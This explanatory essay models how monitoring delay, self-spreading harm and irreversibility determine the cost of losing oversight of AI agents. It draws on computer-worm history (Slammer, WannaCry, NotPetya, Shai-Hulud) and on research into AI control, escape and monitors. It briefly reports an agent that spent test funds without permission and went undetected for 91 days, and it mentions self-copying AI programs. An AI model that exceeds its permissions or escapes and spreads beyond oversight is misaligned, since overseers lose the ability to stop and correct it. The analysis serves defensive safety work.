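# How speed, self-propagation and irreversibility set the cost of losing oversight of an AI model

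## What decides the cost of losing oversight

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools. It can run programs, open websites and move files with little or no human involvement between steps. The companies that build and run agents limit what an agent may do, and they rely on oversight to enforce those limits, which means that somebody watches the agent and can stop it. *Lost oversight* means that a model is acting outside its limits and the people responsible do not know or cannot stop it.

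A loss of oversight can go unnoticed for months. An OpenAI agent spent cryptocurrency test funds without permission on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI discovered this 91 days later, on 25 September, according to the Tom's Guide article *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*. The funds had no monetary value, so the delay did almost no harm. A computer worm or contagious disease that spread for 91 days could do far more. The harm from a lapse of oversight depends on how fast it grows before anyone notices, whether it keeps growing after the model has stopped, and whether anyone can undo it.

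Policy documents more often use the phrase "loss of control", which has no agreed meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares definitions and finds that even the two with the broadest expert backing disagree. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, while the International AI Safety Report counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control. On the Playbook's reading, a coding agent that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions meets the European definition but not the report's, because regaining control was simple.

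*The Missing Boundary* (2026), a preprint on autonomous agents, defines loss of control by an agent's effects on the outside world. The agent must take an action that its operator has not authorised, the action must change something observable, and no safeguard may interrupt the change.

None of these definitions depends on whether anyone has noticed, but noticing greatly affects how much harm a lapse causes. If an agent breaks its limits in front of an operator who halts it a second later, that would be a loss of control under the preprint's definition, although the operator never lost oversight.

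### Detection delay, response delay and exposure time

*Detection delay* is the time from the start of a harmful process until someone responsible recognises it. *Response delay* is the time from that recognition until an effective countermeasure is in place. *Exposure time* is the sum of the two.

A monitor that shortens the detection delay may do nothing for the response delay. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, draws this distinction with a model of an agent that makes repeated attempts at a task. At each attempt the agent may finish within its limits, stop safely, or escape, meaning that one of its actions takes effect outside those limits. Otherwise it tries again. A monitor with the power to terminate the run adds one more way for the run to end. If the chances stay the same at every attempt, the probability that the agent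 sooner or later escapes is

e / (s + g + e + d)

where e is the chance of escape at each attempt, s the chance of completing the task, g the chance of a safe stop and d the chance that the monitor ends the run.

If an agent cannot complete a task within its limits, so that s is zero, and escape and safe stopping each have a 1 in 100 chance per attempt, then without a monitor the agent escapes half the time. A monitor with a 2 in 100 chance of ending the run on each attempt reduces this to a quarter. A monitor that only observes leaves it at half because, as Bouke points out, observation alone does not affect the process.

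The model covers events only up to the escape, and the cost of losing oversight begins there. After the escape, a monitor that only observes has some value because it can shorten the detection delay, provided that somebody reads its records and can act on them.

Public health authorities already measure the two delays separately. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, a study of Liberia, describes a target that dates from July 2021. Under this target, known as 7-1-7, authorities should detect a suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within 1 day and have effective early response actions in place within another 7 days. If they take the full time allowed for each step, the exposure time is 15 days.

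Performance against the target is uneven. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* reports median times across five countries of 6 days for detection, 0 for notification and 8 to complete the early response, but only a minority of events met all the targets. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events in Thailand. Officials detected 85% of them on time, notified 73% on time and responded to 83% on time, but only 50% met all three targets. Multiplying the three shares gives about 51%, so the misses fell on largely different events. For dangerous communicable diseases, officials responded on time in 99% of cases but detected only 71% on time, and even a near-perfect response cannot recover the days lost before detection.

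Such figures are biased because they cover only detected outbreaks. Bouke describes an equivalent bias in records of AI agents, which understate both attempts and escapes when an agent conceals what it does.

### Two patterns of growth

The damage done by a day of exposure depends on whether the harm is bounded or self-propagating. *Bounded harm* is limited by a fixed stock or reach, such as a quantity of gas or ammunition, and ends when the stock runs out. In *self-propagating harm*, victims or copies produce more victims or copies without further action by whoever started it.

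For bounded harm, let r be the rate at which harm occurs, M the fixed stock and T the exposure time. The total is whichever is smaller of the harm done so far and the stock:

H = min(rT, M)

For self-propagating harm, let N₀ be the number of infected people, machines or copies at the start, and d the *doubling time*, the time in which that number doubles during early spread. (The letter d no longer stands for the monitor.) Then

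H = N₀ × 2^(T/d)

until the targets run out.

The table compares two harms. One is bounded and adds one unit a day, from a stock large enough to last. The other is self-propagating, and it starts from one unit and doubles every 3 days.

| Exposure time | Bounded harm | Self-propagating harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 | 2 |
| 6 days | 6 | 4 |
| 9 days | 9 | 8 |
| 12 days | 12 | 16 |
| 15 days | 15 | 32 |
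| 21 days | 21 | 128 |

The self-propagating harm reaches 4 units after 6 days and 128 after 21, so that delay in stopping it makes it 32 times as large. The same delay makes the bounded harm 3.5 times as large. But the bounded harm is the larger of the two for the first nine days, so an observer who compared them after a week would wrongly rank it as the worse one.

If harm doubles every 3 days, 15 more days bring five more doublings and multiply the harm by 32, whether they follow day 6 or day 60, as long as targets remain. Fifteen more days after day 60 would increase the bounded harm by a quarter. A health service could meet the 7-1-7 target, which allows 15 days, and still face an outbreak 32 times its original size if cases doubled every 3 days.

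The formula also gives the longest exposure time that keeps the harm below some tolerable level L:

T = d × log₂(L / N₀)

If the tolerable level is 1,000 units and the spread starts from one, it reaches that level after about ten doublings. That takes 30 days if each doubling takes 3 days, and 30 minutes if each takes 3 minutes. Raising the tolerable level tenfold, to 10,000 units, adds only about 10 days in the slow case and 10 minutes in the fast one. Extra capacity to absorb damage is therefore a poor substitute for a fast response. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) places response between prevention and resilience, as the layer of defence that has to act before a catastrophe reaches global scale. For anything that spreads by doubling, the calculation above gives the time available for that response.

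Bounded harm can also leave no time to respond. If a container empties in ten minutes, only a response within those ten minutes can save any of the stock M, and noticing after an hour is as bad as noticing after a week. People can limit the harm in advance by keeping M small, and they can usually know M beforehand, but nobody can predict the final size of a self-propagating harm from the size of its first unit.

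Doubling time measures how fast something spreads, but not how much of the spread responders must block to stop it. Epidemiologists work that out from the *reproduction number*, R, the average number of new infections that one infection causes. At an R of 2, new infections double every three days if there are three days between one infection and the next, and every thirty days if there are thirty. In both cases, preventing slightly more than half of new infections is enough, because spread dies out when R stays below 1.

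An outbreak takes time to die out and causes further harm as it does. If a countermeasure cuts R to 0.5, each current infection leads on average to half an infection, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, which adds up to one more. A response that starts when there are 128 active infections can therefore succeed and still be followed by about 128 new ones. Cutting R to 0.9 also counts as success, but each current infection then leads on average to nine more.

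### Stopping the model and stopping the harm

When a model causes harm, stopping the model and stopping the harm can take different amounts of time. Stix and colleagues make this distinction within what they call persistence, the difficulty of interrupting a chain of harm. Persistence covers both how hard it is to prevent the AI system from taking further unintended actions and how hard it is to interrupt the harmful process the system has already begun.

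An attack that needs the model to keep running ends when the model stops. For example, if a model breaks into computers one at a time and has to make new decisions for each intrusion, the operator can end the intrusions by shutting it down, though this does not recover data already stolen.

When a process spreads by itself, harm can continue long after the model that started it is shut down. Suppose a model starts a process that doubles every 3 days, and the operator shuts the model down completely on day 6, when 4 machines are infected. The process keeps spreading after the shutdown, and if nobody contains it until day 21, it will have infected 128 machines. An incident report that gave only the time until shutdown would leave out the last 15 days of spread.

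A gas release also continues after someone shuts down whatever triggered it, but only until the fixed stock of gas runs out. An AI program that copies itself is different because the model itself spreads. Stopping one copy does not stop the others, so both clocks run until someone has dealt with every copy.

Stix and colleagues defined persistence and tried to measure it. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They plotted these 12 by severity and persistence but used the same economic estimate for both, reasoning that harms that take longer to interrupt tend to cost more. The plot therefore cannot show a severe harm that ends within the hour, or a mild one that nobody manages to end. They acknowledge that severity and persistence are not always equivalent and invite better methods. Comparing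 a gas release with a worm requires separate measures of severity and persistence, based on times and counts.

### Irreversible harm and spread beyond recall

People may call a harm irreversible because nobody can repair the damage or because nobody can recall whatever is causing it. These two senses are easy to confuse.

*Irreversible harm* is damage that nobody can repair, such as a death or the loss of data with no backup. *Recall* means ending a spread everywhere, so that no active copy remains. Harm can be irreversible whether or not anyone can recall the process that caused it. For example, a death by gas is irreversible even though the gas disperses within hours, while a worm can be impossible to recall even though a technician can repair every machine it has infected.

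| Example | Does the process end everywhere? | Can anyone repair the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent makes wrong entries in a database that has a backup | Yes, when the operator stops the agent | Yes |
| A gas release kills people nearby | Yes, by itself | No |
| A worm circulates among machines whose owners keep backups | Perhaps never | Yes, machine by machine |
| A lethal virus circulates worldwide | Perhaps never | No |

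Recall has to reach every copy, because a single missed one is enough to undo it. If the conditions that allowed the spread still hold and the number of copies doubles every 3 days, one missed copy becomes 128 in three weeks. Partial repair is still useful, because a technician who restores 127 of 128 machines has done nearly all of the job.

Whether damage is irreversible can also depend on what the victim did beforehand. For example, a deletion that would otherwise be permanent is only a nuisance if the owner has a backup.

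Bergen (2015), a philosopher of technology, makes a similar distinction for whole technologies in *Reversible Experiments*. He calls a technology reversible if people can stop developing and using it and can also undo its undesirable consequences. He concludes that burying high-level radioactive waste deep underground meets neither condition. Decades of institutional commitment make it hard to switch to an alternative, and burial contains the waste without removing its radioactivity. The two obstacles are largely separate, so removing one would leave the other in place.

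Bergen's case shows that the ability to reverse a decision can shrink with time, which a yes-or-no table leaves out. Operators seal the waste packages in place and fill in the tunnels, and each step makes the waste harder to retrieve. Longer exposure probably makes recall harder in the same way. In its first hours, a spreading program may be on a few machines whose owners are known, but later it has reached machines that nobody has listed.

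The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way and an afternoon spent on tennis is gone for good. He finds two more useful meanings in environmental debate. The first, from economics, concerns the value of keeping options open while knowledge improves. The second, from ethics, concerns losses that differ in kind from what might replace them, such as the extinction of a species. A death is irreversible in this second sense. The working hours spent cleaning up after a worm, however many there are, are irreversible only in the trivial sense and count as a cost of repair.

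### When mistakes stay correctable

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of an AI system's decisions matters very little. Only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The condition rules out systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. In a low-stakes situation, developers who keep retraining a system can correct its mistakes before they add up to serious or irreversible damage.

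Christiano introduced the low-stakes condition to isolate one part of the alignment problem, the search for a good training objective. He did not claim that the world meets it. His formal version uses two quantities, ρ and k. ρ is the largest difference that any single decision can make to the final outcome if the system behaves well afterwards. k is the latency of training, meaning that the system must finish training on everything up to one decision before it makes the decision k steps later. The product ρk is the damage that the system can do before retraining catches up, and the setting is low-stakes when ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

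The aim is then to keep the total shortfall over n decisions, compared with a well-behaved system, within the order of ρk√n. If ρ is 1 and k is 10, the shortfall is 100 over 100 decisions and 1,000 over 10,000, ignoring constants. The average shortfall per decision falls from 1 to 0.1, so early mistakes matter less as the system keeps working and learning. Mathematicians can prove such a bound only for a mathematically well-behaved class of training problems that excludes neural networks. Christiano gives reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

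The product ρk, like rT in the formula for bounded harm, is a rate multiplied by a delay. Self-propagating harm fits this form awkwardly because ρ counts all the later consequences of a decision. If a single decision starts a spread, ρ includes the harm from the whole spread. Retraining the system the next day does not help, and neither does shutting it down, because the spread no longer needs the system. Where a model can start something that copies itself, shortening k is not enough to make the setting low-stakes. Somebody has to make ρ small, by preventing the model from starting a spread or by being able to contain one.

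The condition also relies on the strong assumption that mistakes are detected immediately. Christiano defines latency as the time retraining takes, but retraining corrects only what the training objective scores as a mistake. For his formal argument, he supposes an objective that scores every decision exactly and without delay. He grants that nobody can compute such scores, since feedback on some decisions takes years to arrive. If a company retrains its model every day but takes 91 days to recognise a certain kind of misconduct, its effective latency for that misconduct is about three months.

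Slow change gives people time to correct mistakes only if they can recognise them. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still do great damage there if people did not understand what the systems were doing, because each step would go unrecognised.

Ending the process on a schedule reduces the dependence on someone noticing a problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use inside the company, provided the setting is low-stakes. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, for example 12 hours, and does work that would take people one to two weeks. The developers then reset the datacentre, which ends whatever the agent may have started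 inside, whether or not anyone has noticed it. In this example, the reset limits exposure inside the datacentre to 12 hours. It does not affect the research findings that the agent sends out, which Buhl and colleagues count among its remaining means of influence. To address that influence, they rely on training meant to keep the agent honest most of the time and on the assumption that the agent is not extremely superhuman.

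## The Slammer worm of 2003: spread too fast for people to stop

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without anyone's help. The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began spreading among computers running a Microsoft database program shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimate that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected machines and think the true number was higher. About six months earlier, Microsoft had released a patch, a software update that fixed the weakness the worm exploited.

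*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) during the first minute. The Code Red worm of July 2001 took about 37 minutes to double, some 260 times as long, but it infected more machines than Slammer. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy) reports more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak.

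The researchers estimated Slammer's worldwide traffic from the worm's attempts to reach a sample of about one in 16,000 internet addresses. This method tracks overall growth well but cannot show when a particular machine became infected. The most precise record also has a gap starting 2 minutes and 40 seconds after the worm began to spread.

At 8.5 seconds per doubling, one infected machine would become 75,000 in about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. Slammer took longer because it ran short of bandwidth, the amount of data that a connection can carry. Early on, each infected machine tried to reach others an average of 4,000 times a second. At that pace, 75,000 machines would have made 300 million attempts a second, but the total peaked at about 55 million, roughly three minutes after the start. By then the copies were competing for the same connections, and some networks had failed under the load.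 The worm also ran out of targets, as more and more of its attempts reached machines that were already infected, and defenders played no part in either limit.

People had hours to respond to Code Red and still failed to stop it. The fast-spreading version appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July 2001. One university campus in the researchers' data began filtering the worm's traffic at 16:30, when infections were near their peak. Most infected machines stopped spreading Code Red around midnight because its author had programmed it to stop then. It started again on 1 August and reached about 275,000 internet addresses that day.

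### What a faster response would have saved

The table shows how many of a total of 75,000 machines Slammer would already have infected if it started on one machine and a response then halted all further spread at once.

| Time from start to complete halt | Machines infected | Share of machines spared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | About 130 to 1,100 | More than 98% |
| 10 minutes | More than 67,500 | Less than 10% |
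| 1 hour | Nearly all | Almost none |

The range in the first row comes from two interpretations of the same measurement. Moore and colleagues estimated that each infected machine infected about seven others a minute, or one every 8.5 seconds, and they treated this interval as the doubling time. If new copies begin spreading at once and infections occur at random moments, the same rate doubles the number of infected machines about every 6 seconds. Under either interpretation, stopping the worm completely after one minute would have kept almost every machine from being infected.

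The starting point is less certain, because nobody found the first infected machine. If the worm started on ten machines, the count after a minute would be ten times as high, and the upper figure would be about 15% of the total. Some observers also saw the traffic reach its ceiling very early. Johannes Ullrich graphed reports from network operators and was amazed that the worm "saturated within 1 minute", as he wrote in a message that Weeks (2003) answered in *1434 traffic*.

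Responders would have had about 81 seconds to stop the worm before it infected 1% of the 75,000 machines, and only 28 more seconds before it infected 10%.

Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which is quick by human standards. The filters relieved congested networks, but Moore and colleagues conclude that they did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before the first filters were in place. Code Red infections doubled every 37 minutes, so an hour's delay would have let them grow only about threefold.

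### How fast a defence must react, and how much of the network must take part

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to work out what a successful defence would need. They modelled 360,000 vulnerable machines, roughly the number Code Red infected, with each infected machine trying to reach others 10 times a second. They varied the reaction time, the blocking method and which parts of the internet took part. Reaction time was the time needed to detect the worm, tell every participant and switch on the block, so it corresponds to exposure time.

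A few lucky hits early in an outbreak can put a worm well ahead of its average course, so the researchers ran at least 100 simulations for each setting and reported the level of infection that 95% of runs did not exceed. They counted a defence as completely effective if it held infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

In the ideal version, every uninfected machine took part. Blocking all traffic from machines known to be infected worked if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. Recognising the worm's own traffic and blocking it, whichever machine sent it, allowed a reaction time of about 2 hours, because a single example is enough to block every copy, whereas a list of infected machines needs a new entry for each infection.

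By the study's formula, the simulated worm doubled about every 14 minutes. The real Code Red was slower, so a defence against it would probably have had more time than these figures suggest. Defences had far less time against faster worms. At 100 attempts a second, a defence that recognised the worm's traffic had to react within 18 minutes to hold infections to 10%, and one that listed infected machines had to react within 3 minutes. At 1,000 attempts a second, the simulated worm doubled about every 8.3 seconds, almost the same as Slammer, and even the defence that recognised traffic had to react within 2 minutes.

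Universal participation is unrealistic, so the researchers also mapped 11,582 networks as they stood on the day of the Code Red outbreak. They tested two groups of defenders against a worm as fast as Code Red, assuming the defenders took two hours to react. When customer networks in 75% of the mapped networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm could still reach more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. When the 40 largest internet providers filtered traffic instead, the worm reached less than 5%. Large providers are more effective because they carry other networks' traffic. The ten largest alone could block almost 90% of the routes between vulnerable machines.

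When a faster worm made 100 attempts a second and the 100 largest providers took part in the defence, even an immediate reaction could not hold infections below 18%. The worm spread along the routes that remained open, which were about 1% or less of the total. A worm as fast as Slammer would grow about ten times as quickly.

The simulations therefore imply that a defence must react within minutes and cover nearly every route. Meeting one requirement does not make up for missing the other, so a block that arrives after ten minutes is little use even with wide participation.

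### Why the defence must be in place beforehand

To stop a worm like Slammer by hand, people would have to notice unusual traffic, identify it, agree on a countermeasure and install it across most of the internet within about two minutes. Moore and colleagues see no conceivable way for system administrators to do this. Any countermeasure sent out after the worm began spreading would also have to overtake it on networks it was already clogging.

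Only measures that need no human decision during the outbreak can work at this speed. These include a patch installed beforehand, a filter that already blocks outside access to a service, and a system that automatically detects and blocks a worm. Somebody has to install the automatic system and give it permission to block in advance.

Patching is the simplest of these, but it depends on owners acting before they have seen any damage. After the first Code Red outbreak, Moore and colleagues tested a random sample of 10,000 of the infected machines each day. In the last week of July 2001, the number of patched machines rose by an average of only 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on 1 August. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned.

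Automatic blocking acts before anyone can check whether an alarm is real, so a false alarm cuts off legitimate traffic. Slammer was unusually easy to block because its traffic was simple to recognise and used a channel that carried little else of importance. Moore and colleagues warn that if it had used the same channel as ordinary web traffic, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm. With a worm as slow as Code Red, a person can review an alarm before anything is cut off. With one as fast as Slammer, even a two-minute review would take up all the available time, so network owners have to decide in advance how many false alarms they will accept.

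Slammer was also easy to notice because it never stopped sending traffic. A worm that fell silent after ten minutes would have left 75,000 infected machines available for later misuse. The researchers estimate that people would have needed hours or days just to identify such an attack, and might never have found many of the machines.

### What people could repair, and how long the worm survived

Slammer destroyed no files. It existed only in a machine's working memory, according to *The decline and fall of Slammer?* (Securelist, 2011), by an analyst at the security company Kaspersky. A restart therefore removed it, but the machine had to be patched before it went back online, or it could catch the worm again immediately. During the Code Red outbreak, many machines became infected while their owners were installing the patch. A restart could not undo the damage from later destructive worms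 such as WannaCry and NotPetya.

Slammer caused harm by overloading networks and disabling database servers. The 911 emergency service's data-entry terminals failed in Bellevue, Washington. Part of Bank of America's cash machine network also failed, and airlines cancelled flights. *SQL Slammer Lessons*, an account by the software company Adiscon, mentions reports that large areas, including Korea, lost their internet connection for around six hours.

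All these services could be restored, but harm done during an outage can be permanent. A customer who cannot withdraw cash on Saturday can usually do so on Monday, but a patient can die if an ambulance is sent late. Moore and colleagues report no deaths from Slammer. If there were none, that was partly luck, because the worm disrupted an emergency service.

Removing the worm from the internet proved much harder than repairing a single machine. In August 2004, a network manager reported on a university security mailing list that what looked like a new Slammer outbreak had doubled the incoming traffic on his network (see the reply by Pearson, 2004). *SQL Slammer Clean-up* (Liston, 2010) still described the worm as "very much present" in November 2010, after a month-long clean-up campaign.

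Activity then fell sharply in March 2011. DShield, a project that collects network logs from volunteers, recorded between 106 and 158 sources of Slammer traffic a day up to 10 March, and between 16 and 52 a day afterwards (Shortt, 2011, *Port 1434*). Securelist saw the number of machines under attack fall from at least 200,000 a day to about 15,000. Neither Shortt nor Securelist found the cause. Both considered the earthquake in Japan and a release of Microsoft patches on about the same date, but Securelist found that neither explanation fitted the evidence well.

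Some traffic continued after that. In *Take Back Wednesday?*, Ullrich (2016) found about 50 sources a day in November 2016, down from 20,000 to 30,000 a day in 2003 and 2004, but could not tell whether they were infected machines or researchers' scanners. The worm had spread in ten minutes, and infected machines were still sending it out more than eight years later, possibly almost fourteen.

The surviving copies of the worm did not cause another outbreak on the scale of January 2003, although a single copy had once been enough to start one. By then, most of the machines they could reach had a patch or were behind a filter.

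### Whether such worms still matter

Slammer arguably belongs to a period of careless security, and worms of its kind may have become rare. Security has improved since then. Sophos, a security company, wrote ten years after the outbreak that organisations had learned to install patches promptly and filter incoming traffic, and that large software makers were producing far fewer vulnerabilities. Attackers' motives may also play a part, since someone who wants money or secrets has good reason to avoid a flood of traffic that administrators notice within the hour.

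These improvements also give people more time to respond. In the model used for the quarantine study, a worm's growth rate is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines. If nine in ten of Slammer's targets had been patched, its doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to about 85, and a response after ten minutes would have been as effective as one after a single minute in 2003. Faster internet connections have the opposite effect, because bandwidth limited how fast Slammer spread.

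Self-spreading programs continued to appear after Slammer. In 2016 Ullrich saw about ten times as many sources of Mirai, which infected devices such as digital video recorders, as he had seen of Slammer in 2003 and 2004. In 2025 and 2026 researchers tested AI programs that copy themselves.

Running on few machines also protects software less than it once did. Before Slammer, attackers had little reason to aim a worm at software that ran on 20,000 machines or fewer, because the worm would rarely have found a vulnerable one. Moore and colleagues calculate that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect all 20,000 in under an hour.

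## WannaCry and NotPetya: stopping a worm and undoing its damage

A machine infected with Slammer needed no further repair once a technician had restarted and patched it. With a destructive worm, people have to halt the spread to prevent further damage, achieve recall by removing every copy of the worm from infected machines, and restore what it destroyed. They can do the last only if somebody kept a backup.

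Two worms from 2017 show how little stopping a worm does to undo its damage. WannaCry struck on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June. Both spread partly through the same flaw in Microsoft Windows (*NonPetya ransomware forced Maersk to reinstall 4000 servers, 45000 PCs*). A researcher halted WannaCry within hours by triggering its kill switch. NotPetya had no kill switch, and the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall its entire computer infrastructure.

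### How a researcher halted WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a victim's files or devices so that attackers can demand money to release them. The worm affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending in the UK. The report looked at England's National Health Service (NHS), which suffered badly even though the worm was not aimed specifically at it.

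The first NHS trusts, which run hospitals, reported problems late on the morning of Friday 12 May. NHS England, which oversees the service nationally, declared a major incident at 4 pm, after its emergency team heard about the attack at 1:06 pm. Nobody had rehearsed for a national cyber attack, and it took until 6:45 pm to decide who would lead the response. Many organisations had lost their email or switched it off as a precaution, so staff passed on information by phone and WhatsApp.

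That evening, roughly half a day after the first reports from trusts, a security researcher registered a web address that each new copy of WannaCry tried to contact before doing any damage. Once the address was active, new copies stopped locking devices. The same step would have come hours too late against a worm as fast as Slammer.

WannaCry locked devices at 34 of England's 236 trusts and at 603 other NHS organisations, 595 of them general practices. Another 46 trusts were not infected but reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems while they waited for central advice. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at about 19,500. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled.

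NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, but nobody collected figures on how many ambulances and patients the five hospitals turned away. At the time of the audit, the Department of Health did not know what the disruption had cost.

### Why the halt was lucky

Defenders could use the web address only because WannaCry's authors had built the check into the worm. Without it, the NHS would have had to rely on patches and filters, and it was not ready to. Microsoft had issued a patch in March 2017. On 17 March and 28 April, eight weeks and two weeks before the attack, the NHS's technology body sent alerts asking trusts to install it. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. The Department of Health had no formal way to find out whether trusts had acted on the alerts.

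General practices tend to close at weekends, which also helped because staff had two days to install the patch before most practices reopened. By Sunday evening, 3,486 practices had installed it, or 44% of the total. Without the halt, many of the rest could have opened on Monday with vulnerable machines while the worm was still locking devices.

Even on the Friday, a few hours probably affected how many trusts were infected. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in either the North region or the Midlands and East region. NHS England believes that the worm reached those regions earlier in the day, before the researcher acted. If that is right, stopping the worm later would have left more trusts infected in other regions.

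### What the halt left undone

Registering the address did not unlock any devices. Two hospitals were still sending emergency patients elsewhere on Tuesday 16 May, and NHS England did not close the incident until Friday 19 May, a week after it began. Trusts had to roll back their systems, restore their data and type in the records staff had kept on paper in the meantime. According to the Department of Health, NHS England and the National Crime Agency, no NHS organisation paid the ransom.

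The worm was also still on some machines. Between 15 May and mid-September, officials found another 92 NHS organisations, including 21 trusts, whose systems were trying to contact the address. Some may have been contacting it as part of their own security work. Others had probably been infected after the researcher registered the address, and their devices remained usable because the address was active.

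If so, other copies were still spreading the worm after the halt. The switch works only for a copy that can reach the address, so a new copy carries on as before on a network that blocks the address or has no outside connection. The protection also lasts only as long as somebody keeps the address running. The only lasting protection for those organisations was to remove the worm and patch the machines.

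### NotPetya: ten days to rebuild one company

NotPetya also demanded a ransom, but Supply Chain Dive describes it as a wiper, a program that destroys data. The author of ordinary ransomware can supply a key that unlocks the files, but no key can restore what a wiper destroys. Victims can recover only the data they had stored where the worm could not reach it.

Jim Hagemann Snabe, Maersk's chairman, described the company's recovery from NotPetya at the World Economic Forum in early 2018. He recounts in BreachExchange's *Maersk Reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers to Recover From NotPetya Attack* that a call from the office woke him at 4 am on 27 June 2017. According to his figures in IT Pro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*, staff installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. He said the job would normally take six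 months.

Maersk had no working computer systems for the ten days it took to restore them, but its staff kept most of its trade moving by hand. Computable, a Belgian technology magazine, reports that Maersk was operating from 76 ports, with one of its ships docking somewhere in the world about every 15 minutes. At that rate, some 960 ships came into port during the outage. The volume Maersk handled fell by only 20%.

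In its second-quarter results, Maersk estimated its losses at between $200 million and $300 million, according to Security Affairs' *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*. That is about $4,000 to $6,000 for each machine reinstalled. Maersk attributed the losses to the interruption of its business, so the number of infected machines would be a poor guide to the cost. The same worm on 49,000 home computers would have disrupted less trade and probably destroyed more photographs and documents that nobody had backed up.

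### Ending an attack after starting it

Maersk may not have been the intended victim. Supply Chain Dive traces NotPetya to a hacked Ukrainian website, and iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection* mentions a suspicion that its real purpose was to infect computer infrastructure in Ukraine. The worm still brought down the systems of a Danish company that operates around the world. Worms spread along the connections between computers, and large companies' networks cross borders, so choosing where the first infection happens does not confine later ones to that place.

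If the people who launch such a worm change their minds an hour later, because it has hit an ally or their government has agreed to a truce, they can't stop the copies by switching off their own computers. They have no list of the infected machines and no more access to them than any other outsider. They can publish what they know about the worm, which may help defenders write a patch or a filter, but then they have to wait for thousands of owners to install it.

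Attackers would have a better chance of stopping a worm if they had built in a way to do it. Code Red's built-in stopping time only paused the worm. WannaCry's web address could stop only the copies that could connect to it. Neither mechanism could restore files. Attackers also have a reason to leave out such a switch, because defenders can use it once they find it.

A self-propagating attack is much easier for the attacker to start than to stop. If the worm has a working kill switch, an attacker who changes their mind may prevent some of the later damage. But if the worm destroys data as it spreads, stopping it won't recover what it has already destroyed.

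### Shai-Hulud: a worm in a registry with one operator

Nobody could block Slammer, WannaCry or NotPetya everywhere at once, because no single organisation runs the internet. By contrast, one company, GitHub, runs the npm registry, a public store of ready-made code packages that programmers build into their own software. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm by stealing the passwords and digital keys to developers' accounts and publishing infected versions of their packages.

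GitHub learned of the attack on 14 September, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. It removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. One company could halt the spread through the registry and remove the copies there. A comparable block against Slammer would have needed most large internet providers to cooperate.

The detection delay is unknown, because GitHub did not say when the first infected package appeared. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, does not establish that date either. It told organisations to go back to versions published before 16 September, but GitHub had known about the worm since the 14th.

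Official counts of its size differ too. On 23 September, CISA wrote of more than 500 packages, while CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) put the figure at more than 180. Some people probably counted packages and others versions, since a package can have several infected versions. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and more than 500 versions, which fits both alerts.

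GitHub could not clean the computers that had already downloaded an infected package, so CISA advised organisations to search their own storage for saved copies of infected packages and to replace all their developers' credentials immediately. Thousands of owners had to do that work, as they had with earlier worms.

A second version followed in November 2025. CyberScoop reports that attackers uploaded its packages over three days, starting on a Friday, and that a researcher at the security company Aikido first noticed them late on the Sunday. Detection therefore took around two days. NCSC New Zealand's alert *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) reported almost 500 compromised packages. The worm also exposed more than 26,000 collections of code on GitHub in under 24 hours.

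The November version also deleted the files in the user's home folder if it failed to steal credentials or had no way to send them out, according to an alert from NHS England. Removing the package from npm could not restore those files.

### A half-hour detection delay that was still too long

The worm's return in May 2026 was recorded with unusual precision. On 11 May an attacker published 84 infected versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a project that makes tools for building websites. The times in the table come from TanStack's *Postmortem*, except the last, which comes from Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*.

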